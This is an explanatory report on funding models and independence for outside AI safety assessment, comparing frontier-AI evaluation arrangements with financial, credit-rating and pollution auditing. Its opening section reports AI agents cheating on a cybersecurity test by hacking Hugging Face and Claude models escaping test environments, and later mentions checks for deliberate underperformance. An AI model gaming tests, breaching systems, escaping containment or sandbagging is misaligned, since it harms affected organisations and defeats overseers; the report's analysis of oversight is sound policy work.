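# Who Pays for Independent AI Safety Assessment: Funding Models, Independence and Market Size

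## What outside assessment of AI is and who pays for it today

Independent AI safety assessment is the testing and review of AI models, and of the companies that build them, by outside organisations. Most of it concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers test their own models before release, for example to see whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An outside assessor repeats that work, extends it, or checks whether the developer's conclusions follow from it. This requires staff, computing power and specialist knowledge, and whoever pays for it may gain a say in what the assessor examines and which findings are published.

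Until the summer of 2026 the field was small and little noticed. Then OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into real organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both incidents and reports that each company then committed to having outside experts examine its safety practices. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out in October that nobody had settled how to fund these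 outsiders.

### What assessors do

People use "testing", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for services that differ widely in cost and in what they can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term. It includes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation, and verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true.

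In a model evaluation, the assessor gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. METR, a non-profit that studies how far AI systems can act on their own, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 worked on early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and several groups could read its written reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance. Even with this access, a score applies to one model under one set of conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative about any other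 setting.

Expert probing relies on specialists' judgment instead of a fixed set of tasks. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The specialists worked through biological scenarios they devised themselves, then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their judgments can pick up things that a test misses but are harder to compare across models.

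An assessor can also review a developer's methods, or its written argument that a model is safe, without rerunning the tests. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do. Because few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks, changed the procedure in response, and explained why it rejected some recommendations. METR did a similar review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. Such reviews need less computing power than new tests, but they rely on the developer's evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that a review of methodology cannot catch errors that appear only when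 someone runs the test.

An audit uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Some leading AI developers already hire auditors for conventional security audits under SOC 2, a common standard for handling customers' data. AI safety auditing is much newer. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's sabotage review among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

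In embedded assessment, the assessor's staff work in the developer's offices. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working this way, with desks, company equipment and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk staff. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only within narrow categories that both sides agreed beforehand. Embedded assessors can follow a model through training and question the staff who make decisions about it, which assessors who receive the finished model a few weeks before launch cannot do.

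For all these services, it matters for funding whether the outsiders are adding to a developer's staff or checking its work. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the purposes of outside assessment, meaning that a developer hires outside people when it lacks biologists, for example, or needs more staff during a busy month of testing. This is ordinary contracting, and nobody expects a contractor to be independent of the client. It becomes a problem when the developer presents the contractors' work to the public as an outside check.

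### Who pays, who chooses and who relies on the result

Each service involves four roles: the party being assessed, the party that pays, the party that chooses the assessor, and the party that relies on the result. In developer-paid assessment, one company fills the first three. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded assessor in September 2026 and funds its work directly, while customers, officials and the public rely on what Accenture reports.

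In other arrangements, one party pays for an assessment and another uses it. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money to other organisations, granted $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests AI models for manipulation. The EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models, relies on the results. The developers of the tested models neither pay for the tests nor rely on the results.

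Even when the developer does not pay for an assessment, outsiders may not learn the result. In a pilot that became public in August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and took no payment for the work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts that Google received a confidential report, while the public learned how the test worked but not how the model scored. The pilot was meant to prove a method, so keeping the score private broke no promise, but it meant that only Google could rely on the result.

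*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, and what the public sees. It also warns against confusing the company under assessment with the people whose decisions the evidence should inform. A hospital or an employment agency that buys access to a model needs to know how the model behaves in its own setting, but rarely has the information from the developer that it would need to find out. A developer that pays for an assessment has little reason to order one for that setting.

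### Why demand falls short

A published finding is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others and it is hard to restrict to those who paid. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that investors and foundations allocate capital partly based on benchmark scores, and that regulators, who cannot see inside the companies, act on public signals such as leaderboards and technical reports. Most of these users can read the results without having paid for the tests.

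Suppose a thorough assessment costs $2 million. The developer would gain $500,000 from finding faults early and reassuring customers, and 5,000 businesses that use the model would each gain $1,000 from knowing its weaknesses. The total benefit would be $5.5 million, well above the cost, but no single party would gain enough to justify paying for the assessment alone. Each business would also do best if others paid and it read the report for free.

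The same reasoning applies to how deep an assessment goes. At depth *q*, going slightly deeper costs *c(q)*, benefits the developer by *d(q)*, and benefits everyone else by a total of *s(q)*. A developer that pays alone stops where *d(q) = c(q)*, but the public as a whole would want to continue until *d(q) + s(q) = c(q)*. As long as others benefit and each further step brings less benefit than the one before, the second point is deeper than the first, so the developer buys less assessment than the public would want.

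Developers can receive part of the benefit themselves. Manufacturers pay laboratories to certify toasters because shops and buyers avoid uncertified ones, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to similarly help AI companies win contracts from governments and regulated industries. These rewards raise *d(q)* and narrow the gap, but mainly for risks that customers care about. They do less for people who never bought the product but would be harmed by its misuse.

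However, a developer may not want to know about problems with its model. An unwelcome finding can delay a launch, so the developer may gain little from looking harder, or even lose by it. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doubted that it could sell its proposed reviews of training runs to developers as help with debugging. As MINT Research summarise the argument, the faults a developer already pursues are those its own engineers understand best, and it has least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider.

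*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses the public-good argument to conclude that states should fund AI evaluation much as they fund standards laboratories, and should make it legally independent of the companies whose systems it measures. But the argument shows only that someone other than a willing buyer must pay, or that someone must require developers to buy more evaluation than they otherwise would. Donations, compulsory charges and legal duties to undergo audits would also satisfy one of these conditions.

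### The assessors and their sources of money

Most private assessors are non-profits, such as METR and Transluce, which specialises in examining the inner workings of models. For-profit firms include Irregular, which tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Gray Swan, which tries to break their safeguards. In September 2026 Accenture became the first large consultancy to enter the field, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads its work at Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. State institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release by agreement with the companies.

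In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated the dedicated workforce for outside AI assessment at perhaps a few hundred people. By their rough figures, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the British institute reported more than 100 technical staff.

An assessor's legal form is a poor guide to where its money comes from. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors, including non-profits, compensation as direct payment or credits for using its models, and some decline it. Brundage and colleagues say that private assessors in general are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. Grants can be substantial. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs difficult tests of AI systems' mathematics, lists $8.5 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 on its *Funders* page. The table below adds two sources that are still largely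 plans. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. Their survey of American law also covers an Illinois statute that will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

| Source of money | How it reaches the assessor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Fees, or free use of models | Anthropic's funding of Accenture, September 2026 |
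| Donors | Grants | Coefficient Giving's $8.5 million to Epoch AI, April 2025 |
| Governments | Budgets of state institutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pooled funds | Payments from a body that collects from several contributors | Proposed fund for verification organisations |
| Law, insurers and customers | Duties or conditions that lead developers to buy assessments | Illinois audits, from 2028 |

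### A map of 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to count these relationships. It uses 75 public system cards, the documents in which frontier developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The paper lists every evaluation that the cards cite, 519 in total, and traces each one to the organisation that carried it out and then to that organisation's funders.

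Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, or about 353, which leaves roughly 166 for everyone else. The paper describes the visible third-party layer as thin and reports that the same outside organisations recur in different developers' cards. Some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

The percentages count cited evaluations, so a benchmark that runs overnight counts as much as a month of work by specialists, and the 68% figure does not measure the internal share of effort or spending. System cards also leave out much of what happens after release. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 release reports by developers with 183 evaluation sources from after release, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. According to the abstract in MCML's publication list, developers' own reporting is sparse and often superficial,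 while outside coverage of bias and harmful content is broader and more rigorous. Outsiders do plenty of testing once a model is on sale, but few are involved before release, when a finding can still change the product.

The funding study also tested whether the money for outside evaluations comes from unusually few sources. A handful of philanthropic, corporate and government funders appear repeatedly, but some clustering would occur even if funding were distributed among assessors at random. The study reports more clustering than chance would produce, by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not show that any funder has distorted a finding. A few foundations that care about the subject and give widely would produce the same pattern. Concentration does create a shared risk, since several assessors could lose funding at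 once if a single funder changed its mind.

This account relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, and they disclose more about grants than about contracts with developers. Foundations often announce their grants, and Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. But the sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 class the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so nobody can trace who funds those testers. The undisclosed funding therefore probably includes more money from developers than from donors, and the overlap that the study found between funders and companies under assessment is best read as a minimum.

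## Why the source of payment can change an assessor's findings

An assessor paid by the company it assesses may still report honestly. Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, so accountants have argued for decades about when those auditors report honestly. Economists have also compared findings before and after a change in who pays, using evidence from company accounts, bond ratings and factory pollution. Writers on AI assessment often draw on this evidence.

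### What an auditor stands to lose

The standard explanation comes from two 1981 papers by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, including *Auditor size and audit quality*. She defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a fault in the client's accounting and report it. An auditor that finds 80% of serious faults and reports half of those it finds would score 40%.

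Payment can interfere with reporting because of how auditors earn their money over time. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the argument. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Competing firms know that the winner's costs will fall after the first audit, so they bid below cost for it, a practice called low-balling. The winner recovers its loss from later fees that exceed the costs it would avoid by losing the client. This excess is the quasi-rent. If an auditor charges a client $3 million a year and would save $2 million by no longer serving it, the quasi-rent is $1 million a year.

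The auditor loses that money if the client leaves, which gives the client bargaining power over the report. DeAngelo argues that the auditor's other clients counter this power. If outsiders learn that the auditor hid a fault for one client, its approval loses value for all the others, and they may leave too. The quasi-rents from those other clients therefore work like a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. She concludes that large audit firms, which have more to lose, will tend to be more independent than small ones.

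A simplified version of the argument needs only a few symbols. Let *Q* be the present value of the quasi-rent from one client, and suppose the auditor has *n* other clients, each worth the same. If the auditor honestly reports a serious fault, the client leaves with probability *p*, so honesty costs *pQ* on average. If the auditor writes a soft report, the truth comes out with probability *q* and all the other clients leave, so softness costs *qnQ* on average. Honesty pays only if

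*qnQ > pQ*, or *n > p/q*.

The size of the quasi-rent drops out because every client is worth the same.

In an example with invented numbers, each client brings the auditor a quasi-rent of $1 million a year indefinitely, which is worth $10 million today at a 10% discount rate. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, an honest report costs the auditor $5 million on average. A soft report costs an average of $1 million for each other client, because the auditor has a 10% chance of losing $10 million from each. With three other clients, the auditor would be $2 million better off hiding the fault. With five, the two costs are equal, and with more than five, the honest report costs less.

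Frontier AI has few companies of this kind. An assessor that worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have only two other clients to lose if it wrote a soft report on one of them. Even an assessor that served all six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 would have only five others to lose, one too few to make honesty more profitable in this example. With two other clients, honesty would be more profitable only if a soft report had more than a one in four chance of being discovered.

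The count should include any client that would leave over a scandal, not only AI developers. A security firm that also tests banks' systems has more to lose from a scandal than a specialist with the same AI clients, if the banks would care about it.

Real clients also differ in value, so an auditor does better financially by being honest if the client under assessment accounts for less than *q/(p + q)* of the auditor's total quasi-rents, or about 17% with the numbers above. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) cites an Australian auditing standard that suggested limiting any one client to 15% of an office's fees. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the probabilities are invented, but both limit dependence on a client as a share of income.

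### Where the model breaks down

The model fails most seriously when clients prefer a lenient auditor. DeAngelo assumes that a company won't pay the price of an independent audit to a firm with a reputation for cheating. This is plausible when investors read the accounts and demand a higher return if they distrust the auditor. But some companies need a certificate only to satisfy a rule, and nobody examines the audit behind it. If such companies learn that an auditor hid a fault, they may hire it for that reason. Exposure, which was supposed to keep the auditor honest by driving clients away, then attracts them, and having more potential clients makes the problem worse.

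Even where clients value honesty, a scandal may not drive all of them away. If only half would leave, the auditor in the example needs more than ten other clients instead of more than five. The chance of exposure also depends on whether anyone repeats the work or sees enough of it to notice a problem.

Simunic and Stein also objected that, as of 1986, nobody had shown empirically that auditors' costs fall significantly as they get to know a client, which is the assumption the whole argument starts from. They also found the connection between the size of the deposit and the chance of discovering a fault very vague. This is a practical problem for AI assessment, where finding the fault is often the hard part. A consultancy with thousands of clients in other industries would do well on DeAngelo's measure even if its staff could not tell that a model was deliberately underperforming on a test.

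The model also treats bias as a calculation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological work by Max Bazerman and co-authors, who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor who sincerely shares the client's optimism isn't weighing *p* against *q*, so a greater risk of exposure may do little to change the report. People can also care enough about the truth to report it at a loss. Some staff of non-profit AI assessors may well be like this, but their employer still has to pay salaries if a client leaves.

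### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues studied a market in which clients had little use for an honest report. In 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a requirement that highly polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and firms that file false reports can lose their certification.

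By the time of the study, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants under the existing system that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

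Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file these audits. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
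- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also did back-checks, re-measuring pollution at a sample of plants under the existing system. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely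 than back-checks to show compliance.

Under the new system, this false reporting of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for dust, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement was therefore unlikely to come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

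About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. Better information about these plants was the most likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator issued its most severe penalties, such as cutting off electricity, in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

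The researchers introduced the changes together, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But that comparison relies on timing instead of random assignment, and something else may have changed at the same time.

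Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If auditors receive a fixed fee from a central pool but plants still choose them, the plants can still shop for a lenient one. If someone else assigns the auditors but the fee doesn't cover the measurements, the auditors will skip them. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing better work, or accept a side payment from the plant.

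In DeAngelo's terms, random assignment reduces *p*, because a plant cannot dismiss its auditor, and back-checks raise *q*. Central payment alone does neither. The experiment therefore only partly supports pooled funds for AI assessment. Such funds would also need to take the choice of assessor away from developers and have someone check the assessor's work.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effect might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

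### Bond ratings before and after 1974

The change in who paid for bond ratings is a cleaner test of the effect of payment, because nobody introduced random assignment or back-checks at the same time. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard and Poor's, the two leading American agencies, originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's did the same in July 1974.

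Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds during and after the four years when only Moody's charged issuers. Moody's ratings were higher during those years. Once Standard and Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this change, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

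In a summary of the research for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings reduced issuers' borrowing costs by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds where the agency had more to gain, measured by higher expected fees, or the issuer had more to hide, measured by lower credit quality. This distortion is modest compared with the fabrication in Gujarat. Investors used the ratings to make decisions and could eventually see which companies defaulted.

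*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same events more favourably. It argues that a contract between agency and issuer should improve the flow of non-public information, so a higher rating may reflect better knowledge of the company. The paper found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the switch to issuer payment, those agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

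These results make it hard to explain the whole increase as a favour to paying clients, but they do not rule out favours. An agency can learn more about all its clients and still inflate the ratings of those who pay most. Its ratings might then predict defaults better on average while remaining too generous to some companies. A similar problem arises if AI developers who pay an assessor also give it better access to a model.

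Later research, summarized in the Review of Finance, also links rating errors to revenue. It found that ratings were most optimistic for whichever type of security was earning the agencies the most at the time. In 2005, rating structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans and similar assets) brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as rating corporate bonds. By 2009, corporate bond ratings brought in more. This is a correlation, and a booming market could produce both high revenue and excessive optimism.

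Another study, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Charging investors instead doesn't guarantee neutral ratings. An investor who already owns a bond may want it to be rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence that investor-paid raters lean towards the client's position, but less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. An AI assessor that depends on an insurer or a donor could face similar pressure, although the funder might prefer a different finding.

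The argument about issuers' fees continues. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports critics' view that issuer payment distorts ratings to the extent that agencies don't sufficiently fear losing their reputation or facing regulatory penalties. Research on accounting firms has examined how strong that fear is.

### Enron and the evidence on accounting fees

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron then collapsed, destroying thousands of jobs and pensions. In DeAngelo's model, the consulting income was dangerous because it increased what Andersen would lose if an honest audit drove Enron away, without adding to the other clients it could lose if caught being dishonest.

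In another respect the case fits the model poorly, because Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had far more clients than the simple inequality seems to require. One explanation is that the people who deal with a client do not bear the same risks as the firm. Using data for 1996, Reynolds and Francis found that the largest client of each leading accounting firm represented less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies the firm audited in the United States. Within the local offices that signed the audit reports, the average client represented about 8%. Losing a large client could mean job cuts in the office and lower pay for its partners. When Andersen collapsed, some of its clients followed their old audit teams to other firms, so the auditors could keep business that Andersen lost.

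The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which placed auditors of public companies under a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, adopted further rules in 2003. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not include this in the Act. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

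The restriction on consulting had weaker support in research than Enron's collapse might suggest. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, which warn of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for another year. Companies that receive this warning are more likely to change auditors, which gives auditors a reason to withhold it. If fees bought leniency, companies that paid more for consulting should have received fewer warnings. The paper found no significant association between the warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees, even after allowing for the possibility that fees and opinions influence each other.

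A study of financially stressed manufacturers, *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, also found no link between consulting fees and these warnings. Companies with higher audit fees were more likely to receive one.

Reynolds and Francis tested whether local audit offices go easy on the clients they depend on most. Their sample covered 6,747 American companies audited by 499 offices. Of these companies, 2,439 were losing money or had negative cash flow, and auditors had issued a going-concern warning to 224 of them. Companies that were large relative to the office's other clients were more likely to receive a warning. In the wider sample, such companies also had less room to adjust their reported earnings. The study estimated each client's importance from its sales rather than from actual fees.

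Their explanation is that a failed audit of a large company does more damage to the auditor. If investors sued over a 10% fall in the market value of a company the size of General Motors, the claim would exceed the annual worldwide revenue of any leading accounting firm. Francis sent the paper to the SEC in 2000, when the agency was considering limits on consulting, and argued that the evidence did not support the fear of fee dependence. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the firms in the study. That tie doesn't make his result wrong, and DeFond and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different measure.

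Some economists concluded that regulators should show restraint. *Auditing the Auditors* (Gunther and Moore, 2002), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, said that market forces had a successful record of disciplining ineffective auditors. It advised against restrictions that would unnecessarily raise the cost of audits. Economists Incorporated's *Auditor Independence* likewise noted that the limits on consulting had received little support from corporate governance scholars.

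These studies are good evidence that dependence on a client doesn't always soften an auditor's report. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody outside the firm can judge. A going-concern opinion is unusual because a bankruptcy soon afterwards exposes an auditor that gave no warning. It is harder to find out that an auditor asked too few questions or accepted a weak answer. The evidence on going-concern opinions doesn't support Koivula and Tlaie's broad claim that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards what management wants.

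### What carries over to AI assessment

Payment distorted findings most in Gujarat, where plant owners wanted to pass and few people checked the auditors. It did less apparent harm where investors relied on the findings and failures were discovered. Developer-paid assessment of AI could resemble either case, depending on who uses the results and how much they can see.

At the start of 2026, developers largely controlled what assessors examined and what the public saw, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that public information seldom gave enough detail to show whether anyone had softened or withheld a negative finding. Both conditions make an overly lenient report less likely to be discovered. Greater public attention since the summer's incidents may have made discovery more likely, and developers that want to reassure customers have some reason to choose an assessor people trust.

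The shortage of clients is also a concern in itself. *Contagious Deregulation* examined audits of organisations that received US federal grants, using reports from 1997 to 2022. Deregulation reduced demand for auditors, which affected organisations that still needed an audit. In the paper's economic model, audits became more expensive and auditors had more reason to give clean opinions, even to clients that misused their grants. Grant auditing is very different from AI assessment, but these results suggest that a smaller market can weaken assessment even for clients whose own obligations haven't changed.

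The biggest difference between AI safety assessment and the Gujarat audits is that AI safety assessment has no agreed measurement to re-check. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same procedures as the auditors. Pollution varies from day to day, but a consistent difference between the two sets of readings was strong evidence of false reporting.

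Two competent and honest AI assessors can reach different results. One may spend longer searching for ways around a model's safeguards or give the model better tools, or the developer may have updated the model between the two tests. If one team reports that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, and a second team gets it to do so after another month of work, the first team may have been lenient or may have run out of time. The second assessment would reveal the problem with the model but not whether payment had influenced the first report.

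An AI assessor also has easier ways to be lenient than inventing a number. It can agree to a narrow set of tests, stop early, or describe a worrying result in mild language. Every figure in the report might still pass a re-check, so a back-check of an AI assessment would need to cover the choice of tests and the unpublished records as well as the scores.

Later events are a weaker check on AI safety assessors than on assessors in finance. Investors eventually learn whether a company repaid its bonds. But if an assessor says that a model poses little risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, years without an attack do not prove the assessor right, because such attacks are rare anyway. Harm might also occur that no one can trace to the model. Fear of exposure seems to discipline large accounting firms, but it could therefore have little effect on AI assessors for the risks that matter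 most.

One alternative is to supervise how assessors work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body for AI modelled on the American accounting board, with the power to revoke an assessor's accreditation. Its inspectors could check whether an assessor followed accepted methods and disclosed its financial ties, even if nobody yet knew whether its conclusion was correct. But the inspectors would need standards to check against, and in January 2026 standards for how developers and assessors should work together were only beginning to emerge.

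Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the party that hires a checker secretly changes something at random and sees whether the checker reports it. For AI, an independent body could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and give that copy to an assessor as part of its normal work. If the assessor couldn't distinguish planted flaws from real ones, this would test both its skill and its willingness to report bad news. The developer would have to cooperate without warning the assessor, and the test would cover only the kinds of flaw that people already know how to create.

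## Assessment paid for by AI developers, and the fee terms meant to protect it

AI developers are the quickest source of money for outside assessment. They want results before a launch, they control access to the model, and the largest can pay immediately. Their payment terms affect how much an assessor risks by reporting bad news.

### How the money reaches the assessor

In a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors because it wants the field to have stable funding, and states that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment on principle. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

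In the contract extracts that OpenAI released with the policy, the assessor is a "Supplier" of "Services", as in any purchasing agreement. A developer can pay an assessor in several ways. It can pay a fee for a single engagement, such as testing one model before launch, or a retainer, a regular sum that keeps the assessor available whenever a new model is ready. It can also give a research grant, which supports work such as designing better tests without requiring a report on a particular model. Or it can promise money for several years, so the assessor can hire permanent staff.

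These arrangements can bring in the same income at very different risk. Suppose an assessor receives $1.2 million a year from one developer. If the money comes as three fees of $400,000, the assessor can lose its next order within months because of a critical report. A retainer of $100,000 a month is secure only for the notice period. A grant of $1.2 million, paid at the start of the year, is safe until the assessor applies for another. A promise of $6 million over five years is the most secure, provided that the developer can't easily cancel it.

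### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as the first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's staff will test models and their safeguards, and will assess alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

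Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work", but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", AFP reported. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that position to the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal Anthropic published in June. Until such funding exists, the company plans to use different funding for different assessors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. At the time of the announcement, it was discussing a pilot with METR that METR would fund.

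The "at least $1 billion" in the announcement is what Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest over five years, not the price of the contract, so Accenture will be spending money as well as earning it. Anthropic describes the purpose as "building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture's press release refers more broadly to investment "in AI safety", which could include a good deal of work unrelated to assessing Anthropic. CNA carried a report that the companies were each "committing" the money, but the companies themselves say only that they expect to invest it. None of these descriptions shows how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture as fees.

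One billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, but it is large for this field. Assuming an assessor costs $500,000 a year to employ, it would pay for 400 people. The whole field employed perhaps a few hundred in January 2026.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. TechInformed's *Accenture Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30000 employee training program* reports that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic called this its largest deployment.

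Accenture buys Claude for its own staff, earns fees by installing it for clients, and assesses whether it is safe. A damaging report could reduce demand for the installation work and waste some of its staff training. Paying for assessments from a pooled fund would not remove this conflict of interest, because the money at stake comes from Accenture's other clients. The installation work also gives Accenture a reason to look for faults, since it would have to answer to those clients if Claude damaged their systems. But it could warn Anthropic about a fault privately, and it has a much weaker commercial reason to tell the public.

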